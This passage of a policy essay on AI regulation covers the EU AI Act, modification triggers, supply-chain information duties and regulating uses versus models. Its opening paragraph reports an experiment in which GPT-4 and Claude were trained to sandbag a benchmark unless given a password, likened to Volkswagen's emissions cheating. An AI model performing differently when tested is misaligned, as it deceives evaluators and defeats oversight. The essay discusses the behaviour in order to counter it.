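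Companies can also design a system to behave differently when it is tested. Yew and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude so that a password in the prompt controlled how well the models performed on a benchmark. They compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which cut emissions only during testing. An authority can make cheating harder by choosing the test files itself and sending them to the live system unannounced. This requires access that a bank using a vendor's hosted model may not be able to give.

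Making modification a trigger helps most with changes made after approval, such as the swap to a distilled model. But it is hard to decide which modifications should count. A bank might adjust its cutoffs every month and its prompt every week. If each change required a filing, the bank would file 64 times a year. If the law counts only changes to the weights, the bank has a reason to change prompts instead. Yew and colleagues expect this under the AI Act, where a company could use a new prompt to get the same effect as fine-tuning and deny having substantially modified the system.

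A trigger based on effect would avoid both problems. For example, the bank could keep 5,000 old files and report any change that alters more than 1 percent of the decisions on them, whether the change was to the weights, the prompt or the cutoff. It would have to replace the files now and then, as its customers change. But no modification trigger applies to a product that had the loophole from the start, such as one that a vendor launches with derived rules.

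Putting the burden of proof on whoever claims an exemption does reach that vendor. A bank that says a committee chose its 45 percent debt limit would have to produce the minutes, and a vendor that says doctors can check its advice would have to show that they catch planted errors. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act currently leaves part of the risk assessment to providers and deployers, using often abstract criteria. A bank that denies having an AI system doesn't have to record why.

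This hurts honest companies with poor records. A small lender whose founder picked a debt limit in 2015 may have no minutes of the decision, and it would face the full high-risk duties even though no model had any part in the rule. A test of effect could let the lender meet its burden by showing how the rule treats different applicants, without proving where the rule came from. Combining the two remedies seems better than using either alone, because the company claiming the exemption already has the files and can run the comparison at little expense.

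Yew and colleagues would go further and replace self-assessment with independent assessment. Recital 125 of the AI Act advises caution about this because certifiers don't yet have much experience with AI. Yew and colleagues also hope that technical standards will close gaps, for instance by settling how to count compute when training is spread across many separate devices. That may take a long time, since the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service.

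Requiring suppliers to pass on information supports all the other remedies, because a bank can't test or report a change that it doesn't know about. Meyers and colleagues found gaps in the AI Act's rules on sharing this information. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, but has no specific duty to warn the companies that build on the model. Providers of smaller general-purpose models don't have to report incidents even to the authorities. Companies that build or use systems don't have to tell the model's maker about serious incidents either.

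Suppose one hospital finds that its reader turns "no fever" into "fever". If a patient is seriously harmed, the hospital has to tell the provider of its high-risk system, and the provider has to tell the authorities. Nobody has a specific duty to tell the company that trained the language model, or the 40 other hospitals whose software uses it.

But a duty to share can become expensive. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written contracts with its suppliers, apart from some open-source ones. Ten providers that use the same 20 suppliers would need 200 contracts, and Meyers and colleagues warn that small providers may struggle to get every supplier to sign. Some suppliers also compete with their customers and have trade secrets to protect. Meyers and colleagues propose standard reporting forms and a shared system for incidents, with safeguards for secrets and competition.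 The 30 companies in this example could then report to one place instead of negotiating 200 contracts, though they would still need contracts for anything specific to one product.

It is also unclear whether such a duty would cover the platforms where many companies get their models. Meyers and colleagues count more than 130 models in Google's Model Garden and more than 1,700 in Microsoft's catalogue. The companies running these platforms know which customers use which model, so they could send a warning within minutes. The AI Act gives the platforms no clear role, because its definition of a distributor refers to AI systems and they mostly distribute models.

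### Regulating uses and not models

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, advises policymakers to decide which harm to address before deciding how to regulate. Much of the disagreement over general approaches comes from people having different harms in mind.

Writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2026, deVadoss argues for regulating how people use AI rather than the models themselves. This is attractive because the bank and the hospital could use the same language model to read their files, and testing that model alone would not reveal the wrong refusals or the missed patients. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that general-purpose models have no single purpose for a rule to address, so regulators fall back on technical properties such as size and compute, and the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

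A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that nobody can certify an AI system for every tool and setting it might meet, including tools that don't exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in the real world, which it compares to how society regulates driving and medicine. The comparison only partly supports the proposal, because drivers and doctors have to pass an exam before they start as well as face supervision afterwards.

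A rule on uses also works only if the law can reach the user, so it does little about stolen weights. This is one reason frontier laws start before release. Rules on uses can also be easier to evade than they sound, because they often depend on what the maker says the product is for. In the table, for example, a maker might take a 24-hour warning out of device law by turning it into a 30-day planning score.

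Wang and colleagues think model developers should still bear responsibility when regulation focuses on uses. A few developers control the core of many products and have great market power. But courts rarely hold makers of general-purpose products liable for everything customers do with them, and telephone companies aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. A developer's duty therefore needs to cover something it can foresee or control, such as the security of its weights or a known fault in how its model reads medical notes.

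### Technical triggers as a last resort

Wang and colleagues' own position is that regulators should choose targets by what a system does and what follows from it. They would allow a trigger based on technology only if it meets three conditions:

- A rule that ignores the technology is demonstrably impractical.
- The harm is severe and plausible, and comes from the technology or how somebody has configured it.
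- The benefits of the trigger outweigh the harm it may do.

They give nuclear safety as an example, because regulators can't wait for a meltdown and then punish whoever caused it. For general-purpose AI, they accept that catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics may justify technical rules.

By these conditions, frontier laws have a reasonable case for a compute threshold, as long as legislators keep revising it. The test in SR 26-2, which depends on whether the bank's software is a "complex" quantitative method, is much harder to justify. It fails the first condition because a supervisor could instead check whether the bank's lending decisions are sound. The "infers" test in the EU AI Act has the same weakness in lending, since lawmakers could have covered every automated credit decision. That would have made the Act much broader, because it would also have covered every lender whose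 software applies one simple rule.

Wang and colleagues note that a compute threshold may still leave out cheap misinformation bots and cover harmless climate models. They add in a footnote that any precise rule can have this problem, and that technical triggers have it because they are usually numbers. A rule about use can have the same fault if it draws a sharp line, such as one between predictions for 24 hours and for 30 days. A vaguer standard, such as whether a doctor has time to check, is harder to get round but also harder to apply in advance.

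The second condition is also open to argument. Wang and colleagues suggest that a duty to put filters on image generators might qualify, because people can make fake intimate images of somebody instantly, cheaply and in large numbers. They admit that users have so far found ways around the filters. The EU's new ban requires safeguards that work without prescribing a filter, which is closer to a rule about effects.

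They also advise regulators to look beyond AI at the other steps that lead to harm, which they call the risk chain. Somebody who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and a laboratory as well as information. Governments can screen orders for dangerous materials and license the people who handle them. In the sixth redesign, a small distilled model may fall below every compute threshold, but its user still has to buy the materials, and the screening works the same way whichever model gave the advice. AI could weaken this barrier by finding a way to use ingredients that nobody screens, so the screening lists would need regular review.

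In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead. Their proposal leaves out narrow systems that perform specific tasks, so the bank's credit model would still need some other rule.

### Neutrality between supply chains

Meyers and colleagues argue that a law shouldn't favour one way of dividing work along the supply chain over another without a good reason, such as making clear who is accountable. They call this principle value-chain neutrality.

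If a bank that builds its whole pipeline makes the same decisions as one that buys the parts from three vendors, applicants to both should have the same protection, and the total regulatory burden should be similar. The AI Act doesn't quite achieve this, since the second bank may need agreements with its suppliers that the first doesn't. The different treatment of identical distilled models is a clearer failure, because no difference in risk explains it.

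Meyers and colleagues mention the number of users as a replacement for compute thresholds. It is easier to measure and harder to manipulate, and it reflects how many people a fault could affect. That measure would suit a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to 20 million people, but not the risks that frontier laws address, because a laboratory's unreleased model has no customers and someone who steals a model counts as only one user.

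The main objection to neutrality is that people may avoid a duty that belongs to everyone. In an example from Yew and colleagues, Microsoft deflected a duty under data protection law to inform students about their data by arguing that their school was responsible. Meyers and colleagues partly accept this objection. Before a product goes on sale, they would usually give one company the main responsibility, which also avoids duplicate checks. After the sale, when harm may come from an unexpected source, they would have every company share what the others need to fix it.

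Sharing information helps engineers find the fault, but a woman whom the bank has wrongly refused also needs somebody to put it right. Under product liability law, as Wang and colleagues describe it, everyone in the chain of sale can be liable to the injured person, and the companies then settle among themselves who pays. Meyers and colleagues don't develop this approach. It would treat all supply chains alike and still give her somebody to sue, if lawmakers extended it to losses like hers. A component supplier usually isn't liable unless the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the product. With a fine-tuned language model, working out which company's part went wrong may be slow and expensive for a court.
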